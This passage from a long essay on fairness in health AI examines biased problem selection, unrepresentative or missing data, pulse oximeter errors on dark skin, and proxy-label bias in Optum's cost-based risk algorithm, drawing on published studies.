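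It is debatable whether all this belongs to problem selection. If a clinic commissions a model to fill its appointment slots, the fault lies in problem selection, because the clinic chose the action at the outset. If it commissions the model to arrange transport and the scheduling office later uses the scores to double-book, the original choice was sound and the fault belongs to deployment. Waiting times would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the clinic intended when it commissioned the model.

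### Is this a fault of machine learning?

A sceptic could accept every figure so far but argue that most of them aren't about machine learning. Sickle cell disease has been neglected for decades; Congress passed a law to address this in 1972. Schmallenbach and colleagues found that research priorities had barely changed since 1999, long before most of today's medical AI existed. On this view, health AI merely inherits an unequal research system, and the remedy is to fund research on neglected diseases, whether or not it uses AI.

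The tests for a distinct source of unfairness don't consider where a fault came from, so problem selection could still qualify even if its faults have older origins. The sceptic's point about remedies is harder to answer. If funding more research on sickle cell disease would also produce the missing models, problem selection in AI needs no remedy of its own.

The usual reply is that machine learning further steers researchers towards problems with plentiful data. A researcher with a grant and 50 willing patients can run a small drug study, but may not have enough data to train a reliable image classifier. Rokach writes that AI tends to follow "the path of least data resistance". Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, report earlier explanations for radiology's lead: hospitals digitised their images early, large labelled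 collections existed, the task was well defined, and scanner makers could add AI to machines they already sold. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025) points out that standardised electronic records are often unavailable in poorer countries. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that medical AI takes on the priorities of the technology industry as well as those of research funders.

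Funding alone may not be enough to produce a model for a neglected disease. Menstrual cycles, for example, are often missing from medical records, according to Chen and colleagues. A funder could pay for a model of a condition that varies over the cycle and find no data to train it on. Someone would first have to start recording patients' cycles.

The evidence that data availability has a separate effect is suggestive. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that methods based on images made up 37% of AI work on cancer and 0.9% of AI work on health disparities, as one would expect if developers choose problems that have images. But researchers who study disparities may be asking questions that images cannot answer. Haematology, a counterexample, has rich data from blood tests and genetics but only 1.7% of the AI trials in Rokach's results. Images are also not confined to the diseases of the rich, since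 doctors use chest X-rays to look for tuberculosis. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare how often projects use AI across diseases with similar funding and burden but different amounts of data.

The study of missed appointments is a better answer to the sceptic. Black patients missed more visits at the clinic that Samorani and colleagues studied because of social inequality that existed before anyone built a model. But the racial gap in waiting times disappeared when the scheduling program treated everyone as equally likely to attend, so the clinic could have overbooked without creating that gap. It arose because the clinic fed individual predictions into a schedule designed to save time overall, and more research funding would not have closed it.

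The objection holds for part of this stage. When a group merely lacks a model, the cause may be mostly an old inequality in research, made worse by machine learning to an unknown degree. But when someone bases a harmful action on a prediction, machine learning is part of the cause.

### Mapping needs against tools

To check for faults at this stage, a hospital or funder has to start with patients' needs, for example by listing the conditions that cause the most illness and death in each group it serves. Beside each condition, it can note any model in use or in development and what staff do with the predictions. It should then explain why any condition that causes much illness or death has no model, and why any model is used in a way that makes life harder for the people it flags. The list should name the health need itself, because substituting a convenient proxy, such as future cost, is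 a separate fault in how the outcome is defined.

A health need with no tool on the list is not always a sign of unfairness. A prediction is useful only if staff would act differently for high-risk patients, and for some conditions the best treatment is the same for everybody. A hospital that estimates disease burden by counting recorded diagnoses will underestimate any disease its doctors tend to miss, which is one reason to ask patients as well as consult the records. Tools that exist but do not reach everyone should stay on the list, since unequal access is a deployment problem.

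Many bodies now recommend consulting patients early. The NHS Race and Health Observatory's *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (September 2026) called for patients from diverse communities to be involved early in the health service's use of AI. *Examining inclusivity* (Marko, Neagu and Anand, 2025) reviewed 129 articles and recommended seeking the views of marginalised communities throughout design, for instance by including Indigenous communities in the development of remote care. *Nteasee* (2024) asked experts and the general public in Africa what health AI should do. These sources offer advice and opinion but do not prove that consultation leads to fairer tools, and developers can ignore the people they consult.

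The timing of patient input matters more here than at later stages. Patients who see a finished no-show model can comment on its accuracy or privacy policy, but if the clinic asks them before building it, they can explain that they missed a visit because they could not get time off work. The clinic may then do better to open in the evening than to build a model.

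## Data collection: who is recorded and how accurately

A team can choose a worthwhile problem, plan a helpful response, and still have poor records to work with. The dataset may contain too few patients from some group. It may contain enough of them, but with more blanks in their records. Or the records may be complete and wrong, because an instrument works less well on some people's bodies than on others'. More patients can make up for a shortage of patients, but they often bring the same blanks and the same faulty readings with them. (Missing diagnoses are a separate fault, since they corrupt the label and not the features.)

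### Too few patients

Some groups are severely underrepresented in health research. Wang, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science*, added up the participants in two decades of studies that search the genome for variants linked to disease. People of European ancestry made up 87.0% of participants and 9.0% of the world's population. For people of African ancestry, the figures were 1.1% and 15.5%. The total of 1.83 billion participants must count many people more than once, but that could hardly explain so large an imbalance. Research on electronic health records is also uneven. In 2024, 39.7% of the papers concerned the United States and 2.5% concerned Africa, which has 18.6% of the world's people. Chen and colleagues note that, as a consequence of such imbalances in genetic data, genetic risk scores are more accurate for people of European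 ancestry.

A shortage of women's records can make a model less accurate for women. Developers usually fit a model by reducing its average error over all training patients. If women are 6.38% of those patients, an adjustment that lowers men's average error by one point improves the overall average even if it raises women's by fourteen. This is a problem when one formula can't suit both sexes, but not when the same signs predict illness equally well in both, because men's records then improve predictions for women too.

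Small numbers also make patterns unreliable, because a sign that precedes illness in a handful of women could be a coincidence. Including more women eases both problems, but the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so ten times as many women would cut it by about two thirds.

In 2019, Google's DeepMind and the US Department of Veterans Affairs announced a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to two days in advance. They trained it on the records of 703,782 adults, of whom 6.38% were women, and it performed worse for women. Chen and colleagues attribute the worse performance to the small share of women in the data. The original paper's sentence on this, quoted in Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*, reports both facts without saying that one caused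 the other. The data still included nearly 45,000 women, which is more than the total number of hospital stays in the Taiwanese readmission dataset.

*An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, from the University of Michigan, describes how Jie Cao and colleagues there later examined the explanation. DeepMind had not released its model, so the team approximated it with 160 decision trees trained on VA hospital records, in which 94% of the patients were men. They tested this model on other veterans and on patients at Michigan's hospital, about half of whom were women. They then trained it further on Michigan records, adding ten trees, and tested it again. The table gives the AUROC for severe kidney injury.

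| Model | Tested on | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on veterans | Veterans | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained on veterans | Michigan patients | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Extended with Michigan records | Michigan patients | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Extended with Michigan records | Veterans | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The extra training halved the gap between the sexes at Michigan, but among veterans the gap grew slightly. Cao's team then selected Michigan women who resembled the women veterans in age, race, and rates of chronic kidney disease and heart failure. The extended model worked about as well for them as for other Michigan women, so those characteristics did not explain the gap among veterans either. The team suspects that VA hospitals treat women differently from men in ways that change what the records contain.

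Part of the finding, which the team called "troubling", rests on very few patients. Only 94 women in the VA dataset developed severe kidney injury, and the team kept just a fifth of the patients for testing. The 95% confidence interval for women veterans was 0.65 to 0.77 before the extra training and 0.63 to 0.75 after it, so the slight decline could easily be due to chance. The gap between women and men is too large to dismiss as chance.

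The ten new trees were built from records of patients at Michigan, so the experiment shows only that records of women in another health system did not fix the model for women veterans. More records of women veterans might have fixed it. A scarcity of those records could therefore still be part of the explanation, but a general lack of women in the training data can't be all of it.

Models that predict kidney injury in intensive care seem to transfer from one sex to the other. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* tested this and found no problem after accounting for differences in how common kidney injury was. Intensive care units monitor all patients closely, which may leave less room for differences in care to affect the records.

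### Changing the mix of training images

A cleaner test of scarcity is to train the same model several times, changing only the mix of patients. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, did this with two public chest X-ray datasets, NIH and CheXpert. They trained models on sets of equal size in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the patients were women, and tested each model on equal numbers of women and men. They repeated this with ten different splits of the data for each disease, and used only one image per patient because some patients had more than a hundred.

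Scarcity alone does not explain the gap, because in most of the comparisons the models did not do better on whichever sex formed the majority in training. For pneumothorax, in which air around the lung makes it collapse, the models did better on men in the NIH images whatever the mix of men and women in training, even when the training set contained no men. In CheXpert the reverse was true, and they did better on women.

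Other researchers had suggested that breast tissue obscures the lungs in women's X-rays. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, and the gap remained. A biological cause should also have produced the same pattern in both collections. When they trained models on one collection and tested them on the other, the large gap appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the model was trained on. This suggests that the cause lies in the NIH images or their labels, which contain many errors, rather than in what the model failed to learn about women.

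Chest drains are one possible explanation. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the illness. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found drains in 49.5% of the NIH images of men with a collapsed lung and in 42.8% of those of women. If a model detected 95% of cases with a drain and 60% of cases without one, its sensitivity would be 77% for men and 75% for women, so drains could explain a small difference but not a large one. In CheXpert, the imbalance is mainly among patients without a collapsed lung, where 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women have a drain. A model that relied on drains would give more false alarms for men, which fits the reversal that Weng and colleagues found. Training on equal numbers of women and men would not change this, because the share of each sex with a drain would stay the same.

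Studies of skin disease give more support to the idea that adding underrepresented patients to the training data helps. Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology with the Fitzpatrick 17k Dataset*, trained models on some skin types, tested them on the others, and found that they were most accurate on skin similar to that in their training images. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, found that existing models did worse on dark skin, and that further training on a varied set of images closed the gap. Their set had only 656 images, so the estimate is rough. But the result makes sense, because a rash can look quite different on dark skin, and a model can't learn that difference from more photographs of pale skin.

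Rebalancing the data is therefore worth trying, and Weng and colleagues report that it still often works best among the available remedies for chest X-ray models. It fails when the unfairness has a cause other than imbalanced data. Chen and colleagues also cite work in which starting from a balanced dataset and then adapting the model to an imbalanced one did not remove the problem.

### Blanks in the record

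Patients appear in medical records only if they see a provider who keeps them. Chen and colleagues report that in the United States, uninsured Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients with private insurance to have a primary care doctor who uses electronic records. Undocumented immigrants may avoid health services because they fear deportation. Someone who seeks care only in an emergency has a record of little beyond that emergency, without earlier blood pressure readings or a list of long-term illnesses.

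Information can also be missing because a form has no category for it. Arias-Duart and colleagues looked for bias in a Spanish project on diseases of ageing and found that a study of hearing loss used standard occupational categories that did not include homemakers. When the researchers added that category, 35% of the women and none of the men belonged in it. Without it, a model would have had poor information about these women's work. Recruiting more women would not have helped, because they would have filled in the same form.

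The simplified HOSPITAL score shows how missing data can affect a prediction. In the earlier example, three admissions in the previous year raised a patient's score from three to five. Suppose another patient was just as ill that year but had no insurance and stayed at home each time. The record shows no admissions, so the score is three. A nurse can't tell from that score whether the patient was well or couldn't afford to come. Admissions to a different hospital can also be missing from the record if the hospitals don't share data.

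A machine-learning model can also use the fact that a value is missing as a predictor. The process of care can predict survival better than patients' physiology does. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), a large study of laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals, the timing of the order predicted three-year survival better than the result did for 118 of 174 tests.

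The timing of a medical test can show how worried a doctor was about the patient. A blood count at ten in the morning may be part of a routine check, but at three in the morning, someone was probably worried enough to wake the patient. The hour reflects everything the doctor had noticed, including things nobody wrote down, whereas the result gives only one measurement. A second test soon after the first is another sign of concern. If a patient has no test, usually no doctor was worried about them.

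A model trained mostly on people with good access to care learns that no test means low risk. It then rates people who had no test because they had no doctor as healthier than they are. The same thing can happen inside a hospital if staff take one group's symptoms less seriously and so order fewer tests for them.

Collecting records from twice as many uninsured patients would double the number of missing test results. Also giving the model each patient's insurance status might help somewhat, since it could then learn that a missing test means something different for each group. But it still couldn't recover the result of a test that nobody did, so it couldn't identify which uninsured patients were ill. It is better to obtain the missing information by testing people, asking them, or linking records from several hospitals.

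Removing clues to a doctor's concern, such as when tests were ordered, deprives a model of useful information, because that concern is often correct. But hospitals also differ in when they order tests, so a model that relies on timing may fail at another hospital.

Sometimes the missing data is the patient's demographic group. Chen and colleagues point out that Canada and France do not record race or ethnicity in their national health databases, so nobody can compare a model's errors by race there without first gathering that information elsewhere.

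### Instruments that misread some patients

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It shines red and infrared light through the skin and measures how much comes out. Skin pigment absorbs some of this light, and the device tends to read too high in people with dark skin. A laboratory test on blood from an artery is more accurate, but it requires a needle.

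*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial tests taken within ten minutes of them. One set came from patients receiving extra oxygen at the University of Michigan, and the other from intensive care units at 178 hospitals. When the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, which most staff would find reassuring, the arterial test showed an oxygen level below 88% roughly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. At Michigan, this happened in 88 of 749 measurements from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6%). In the larger set, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%.

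The study used the race recorded by the hospitals and did not measure skin tone. It included only patients whose doctors had ordered an arterial test. These patients are sicker than most, so the rates don't apply to everyone who wears an oximeter.

*Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment Eligibility Among Patients With COVID-19* (Fawzy and colleagues, 2022) found a similar difference in more groups. It used the same cut-offs but counted patients instead of measurements. The oximeter missed low oxygen in 28.5% of Black patients, 29.8% of Hispanic patients and 30.2% of Asian patients, compared with 17.2% of white patients. Doctors were using oxygen levels to decide who should receive Covid-19 drugs, and the oximeter was slower to identify Black and Hispanic patients as eligible.

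The FDA warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect pulse oximeter readings. Its 2013 guidance had let manufacturers test a device on as few as ten people, two of them with dark skin. In January 2025 the agency proposed a minimum of 150 people with a range of skin tones. Wang, Boyd and colleagues include oximeter testing among their examples of unrepresentative research. The tests included too few dark-skinned people, which seems to have led to devices that give inaccurate readings on dark skin. Better tests may improve future devices, but they won't correct the readings that hospitals have already stored.

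Those oxygen readings go into many risk scores. The National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse, gives three points for an oxygen reading of 91% or less and one point for 94% or 95%. If a patient's true level is 91% and the device shows 94%, the score is two points too low. A total of five calls for an urgent review, so this error can determine whether the patient gets one.

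A machine-learning model has the same problem, and the Michigan figures show why rebalancing the data doesn't fix it. Suppose a developer trained a model on those measurements to predict whether a patient's true oxygen level is below 88%, using only whether the oximeter reading fell between 92% and 96%. The true level was below 88% for 187 of the 3,527 readings in that range, so the model would predict a 5.3% risk for everyone in the range. For Black patients, that is less than half the true rate of 11.7%. If the developer gave both groups equal weight, the predicted risk would rise to 7.7%, which is still too low for Black patients and more than twice the true rate for white patients. Collecting more readings in the same proportions would not change these figures.

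The developer could add each patient's race as an input to the model. For those readings, the estimated risk of a dangerously low oxygen level would then be right on average, at 11.7% for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients, but the model still couldn't identify which patients had one. Race is also a crude guide to skin tone, so a light-skinned Black patient would get too large a correction and a dark-skinned Asian patient might get none. Other features, such as breathing rate, could recover part of the lost information, but recovering all of it would take a better device or an arterial test.

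In other cases, each machine works properly but the equipment differs between groups of patients. Most participants in the Spanish hearing study had cochlear implants from one manufacturer, and Arias-Duart and colleagues caution that its findings may not hold for people with other implants. Adding patients with different implants would help, because the study's problem is a lack of variety rather than wrong readings.

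### Checking a dataset before training

Each of these faults needs its own check. For scarcity, a hospital can compare the patients in the dataset with the people it serves, then train the model several times, adding more records from the smaller group each time. If performance for that group is still rising when all the records have been used, more of them would probably help. If it levels off early, something else is wrong. AEquity, a tool from Mount Sinai in New York, uses this idea to help developers decide whether to gather more data or change the label. Gulamali (2025) reports that it worked across several datasets and types of model, and Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data* shows its use on chest X-rays.

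A hospital can check whether data is missing more often for some groups by comparing how often each field is empty and how often patients are tested in each group. These counts don't reveal faulty instruments. To detect those, the hospital needs to compare ordinary readings with more accurate ones taken from the same patients at nearly the same time.

Developers often use data that somebody else collected, and can't run these checks unless the collector has explained what the data contain. The STANDING Together recommendations, published in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2025), were written to address this problem, with contributions from more than 350 people in 58 countries. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for dataset publishers, who should describe who is in the dataset and who is absent, how attributes such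 as ethnicity were recorded, what is missing and why, and any known biases. The other 11 are for data users, who should identify groups at risk of harm, test how the model performs for them, and report the limits they find.

Documenting a dataset makes its faults easier to notice but does not remove them. A developer who reads that 12% of patients have no recorded ethnicity still doesn't know those patients' ethnicity. Documentation also depends on the publisher knowing what to look for. Before 2020, few people would have thought to warn that oxygen readings were less accurate for Black patients.

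Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA have automated part of the search for shortcuts, such as the chest drain, that let a model guess the label without recognising the disease. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents their tool, G-AUDIT. The study has since appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026). G-AUDIT gives two scores to each attribute of a patient or an image. Utility is how strongly the attribute is associated with the label. Detectability is how well a computer can work out the attribute from the image, text or measurements that the model will see. A model can exploit an attribute only if both scores are high.

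In 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, the year of the photograph and its original height and width had the highest combined scores, above age, sex and skin colour. Drenkow and colleagues had resized all the images, but a computer could still infer the original dimensions, with a detectability between 0.86 and 0.89. Image size probably reflects which camera or clinic produced the photograph. If one clinic sees mostly cancers, a model can learn to recognise that clinic's camera. In a separate calibration, a model that relied on an artificial shortcut of the same strength could lose about 0.2 in AUROC once the shortcut stopped working.

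The tool also picked out missing values, which made up many of the easiest attributes to detect in records of 34,386 intensive care patients. One was a missing temperature, which the dataset stored as a negative number.

In two of three tasks that involved recognising stigmatising language in a set of doctors' notes, the label was more strongly associated with medical specialty than with the patient's race or sex. But all the obstetric patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty as a shortcut could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

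The audit can only test recorded attributes, and Drenkow and colleagues excluded skin images that had any attribute missing. A low score also does not mean that a group is safe. Skin colour had a utility of zero, meaning that it does not help predict whether a lesion is malignant, but a model could still miss more cancers on dark skin because it had seen too few examples of them. And a hospital that ran the audit on oximeter readings without arterial tests to compare them with could not tell that the readings were too high.

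## Outcome definition: choosing what the model predicts

Even if every oxygen reading in a dataset were correct, a developer would still have to decide what the model should predict. Often, nobody records the quantity that matters most.

A hospital might offer a programme of extra nursing and appointments for patients with complicated illnesses, and want to enrol those who would gain most from it. A patient's gain is the difference between a year with the programme and the same year without it, and nobody can observe both. Developers therefore use need as a proxy for gain, assuming that the patients with the greatest need gain the most. Need isn't in the records either, so they train the model to predict a recorded proxy for it, such as the amount spent on each patient's care.

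Ordinary tests of accuracy don't detect this, because they compare predictions with labels. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls this the "label-matching" view of accuracy, and calls the fault it hides "target specification bias". *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) calls a similar problem "target variable bias". A poor proxy is not always unfair. For example, if spending understated everyone's need by a fifth, the ranking of patients would stay the same. Label choice bias arises when the relationship between the proxy and the real target differs between groups.

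### Equal costs, unequal illness

Let R be a patient's score, C the cost of the patient's care in the following year, and H the number of chronic illnesses the patient has in that year. B and W stand for Black and white patients. If Black and white patients with the same score cost the same on average, then

E[C | R, B] = E[C | R, W]

Now suppose that the health system spends an average of a dollars per illness, whatever the score, but that a is lower for Black patients. For each group, average cost at a given score is a times the average number of illnesses. The two average costs are equal, so the group with the lower a must have more illnesses:

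E[H | R, B] / E[H | R, W] = a(W) / a(B) > 1

For example, suppose spending is $2,000 per illness for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients. If the hospital enrols everyone with a predicted cost of $8,000 or more, a white patient qualifies with four illnesses but a Black patient needs five, because four illnesses give a predicted cost of only $6,400.

Real spending doesn't rise in exact proportion to illness, but much the same thing happens whenever one group gets less care at each level of illness. Even if the model predicted next year's bills to the dollar, Black patients would still have to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

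Extra information can even make the ranking worse. Suppose people who live far from a clinic are somewhat sicker than their other records suggest, but cost less because they go less often. Adding distance as a feature would help the model predict cost more accurately by lowering these patients' scores, even though their need is a reason to raise them.

### A score for extra care

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues documented this pattern in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for such programmes. Wyden (2024) named its maker as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, in a statement for a Senate hearing. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

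Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm closely, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the next year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

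Some simple comparisons would have reassured the hospital. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so they seemed to have more than their share of places. The scores also predicted cost almost correctly in both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

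At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs showed that Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The difference in long-term blood sugar was 0.6 percentage points, which earlier research links to a difference of about 30% in the death rate.

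Unequal spending explains how both results can be true. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, it spent $1,144 less. Spending on Black patients was lower for surgery and specialists, but higher for emergency care and dialysis.

Lack of insurance cannot explain this, since everyone was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including poor transport, too little time for appointments because of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The cost study does not measure how much each reason contributes.

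To estimate how many places a fairer selection would change, the team simulated one. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A hospital should not expect a new model to reach that second figure, although it is widely quoted. The simulation used the number of conditions each patient turned out to have, which no model knows in advance. It also exchanged patients in one direction only, so sick white patients below the threshold stayed there. The team's other experiment gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve.

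### Changing only the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, again without race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, and how many of those patients were Black.

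| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the label it was trained to predict, but none did badly on the others, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could have defended any of the three. Yet the choice of label almost doubled the number of Black patients in the top group.

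After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted Optum, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the sample, features and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction. The new index still included cost, although PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* described the repair as a switch from financial to biological data.

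This is the clearest case of a distinct source of unfairness in health AI. The algebra above shows that the harm can occur even with perfect records and a perfect model. It also leaves a specific pattern, in which the groups match on the label but differ on the real target. A model that had failed to learn from Black patients' records would probably have made larger errors in predicting their costs too.

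Changing the label removed most of the bias, while remedies for other faults would have done little. The developers had already excluded race. Adding it back would have corrected the small remaining error in predicted cost, about 3% at the median score, but Black patients would still have been sicker at the same score. A shortage of records is also unlikely to have been the problem, since Optum found the bias among 3.7 million people.

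Unequal access to care lay behind the unequal spending, but the developers could repair the label while access remained as unequal as before.

Optum accepted the researchers' numbers but disputed their importance. According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the company called their conclusion "misleading" because the cost model was only one of several things meant to guide patient selection, the most important being the doctor's expertise. According to PBS, a spokesman told reporters much the same.

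The hospital's enrolment records can be used to test this defence. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random at each score, keeping the same enrolment rates, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. So doctors who could see a patient's records and claims corrected little of the bias, if any. Enrolment also depended on factors outside their control, such as the patient's practice and continuous insurance. These results come from one hospital, and doctors elsewhere may do better.

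### Training on patients' pain

An expert's judgement can be a poor label too. Radiologists commonly grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Researchers developed it decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from knee damage that the scale does not measure. The cause affects treatment, because surgery and physical therapy can help a damaged knee but do nothing about stress.

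A team that included two researchers from the cost study used machine learning to tell these explanations apart. They trained a model on 25,049 knee X-rays, with the patient's own pain score as the main label. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and other standard features, to steer it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. They then tested it on 1,295 other patients.

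Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale than that of the other patients, nearly all of whom were white. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same standard grade from a radiologist, and 6.1 points among patients with the same score from the new model. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap and the model's score for 43%. The score also accounted for more of the pain gaps by income and education than the grade did.

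The model's only input was the X-ray, so it had no information about a patient's stress. It might have used signs of race in the image to predict pain, but it also predicted pain better than the standard grade did within racial groups. Something visible in the knee that the grade leaves out seems to explain part of Black patients' extra pain.

Changing the label helped even without Black patients in the training data, and including them helped further. When the team removed all Black patients from the training set, the model accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did. With training sets of the same size that included Black patients, it accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

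*Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain*, which used data from five racial and ethnic populations, found that the radiologists' grade was strongly associated with pain, even in knees with mild disease. But a grade can track pain among patients in general and still miss much of the difference between groups. The same paper notes that reported pain also depends on mood, expectations, past experience and social setting, so pain is an imperfect measure of joint damage. The new model explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade.

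Replacing the grade with the model's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. To inform that decision, a model should predict how much relief the operation would bring, which the study did not measure. The team also could not say which features of the knee the model was using. The study provides good evidence that the old label missed something important, but much weaker evidence for using the new label to choose patients for surgery.

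### A buyer who wants lower costs

The cost study assumes that the programme existed to help the sickest patients. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was partly reasonable, because the programme was also meant to save money. The hospital treated its patients under risk-based contracts, in which a provider typically loses money if care costs more than expected.

Suppose a buyer in this position openly wants only to lower spending. Cost is then close to the real target and no longer a proxy for need. The scores predict cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so someone checking them against the buyer's target would find almost nothing wrong. Black patients at the threshold are still sicker than white patients at the threshold, so the harm is the same as before. But the fault now lies in the buyer's aim, which is part of problem selection, and a developer could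 not fix it by finding a label that better matches the target.

Even this buyer would probably have chosen the wrong label by predicting total cost. Someone who takes an expensive drug for life will cost a lot next year with or without a care programme. These programmes mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and they tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home. A buyer who wants savings should therefore predict avoidable cost. In the experiment, predicting avoidable cost instead of total cost raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%, and predicting chronic conditions raised it to 26.7%. On these figures, a little over half of the total difference came from choosing a label that didn't fit the buyer's own goal, and the rest came from the goal itself. The split is rough, because no programme could prevent every emergency visit and hospital stay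 that the team counted as avoidable.

The fairer illness model would also have served this buyer almost as well in finding patients with avoidable costs. The patients it ranked highest accounted for 18.2% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model.

One argument for putting savings first is that a programme that pays for itself can take more patients, while one that loses money may close. But people who have gone without care have low bills, and treating them properly may raise those bills. If an insurer judges managers only on savings, they have a reason to leave such patients out.

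Obermeyer (2025), in *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform*, argues that AI can often improve care and lower costs at the same time. His example is the implanted defibrillator, which stops dangerous heart rhythms. Two thirds of these devices never fire, while more than 300,000 Americans a year die suddenly from such rhythms. A model that predicts sudden cardiac death could spare some patients a useless operation and direct devices to others who need them. Savings on unnecessary treatment make both gains possible, but they help less where the problem is that a group has had too little treatment.

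An outsider may not be able to tell whether a company chose to predict cost for convenience or because it cared about cost. KFF's *Is AI Better for Patients?* (2026), an interview with Optum's chief executive by a US health policy organisation, raises the problem of a company that bears the financial risk and also builds the AI that decides who gets care. A written aim, agreed before anyone builds the model, would make the company's reason easier to judge. In the 2019 case, the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, and it failed by that standard.

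### Since 2019

When the study came out, the industry usually judged algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries had recently compared the ten most widely used algorithms on that basis. Some developers have since changed their labels. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, Obermeyer said that his team and the maker of the original algorithm had created a version that predicts several measures of health need. He told TIME that the team had worked with some of the companies involved and "undid a lot of that bias". Both accounts come from someone who helped make the changes, and figures on who joined the programmes before and after would be stronger evidence.

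*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) reported biased algorithms throughout the health system, based on work with dozens of health care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. It is a practical guide drawn from that experience, so it can't show what proportion of algorithms are biased.

Obermeyer's testimony to Congress in December 2025 focused on evaluation. He said that the FDA should test whether an AI system predicts what its makers say it does, using new data that represent the whole population, and that such testing can catch racial bias. He also cited reviews which found that many authorised devices rely on small datasets from a single site and come with little information about bias. Obermeyer co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that helps to evaluate health AI. The test he proposes is a good one, but its result depends on which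 outcome the evaluator uses, and a regulator who tested Optum's algorithm against future cost would have passed it.

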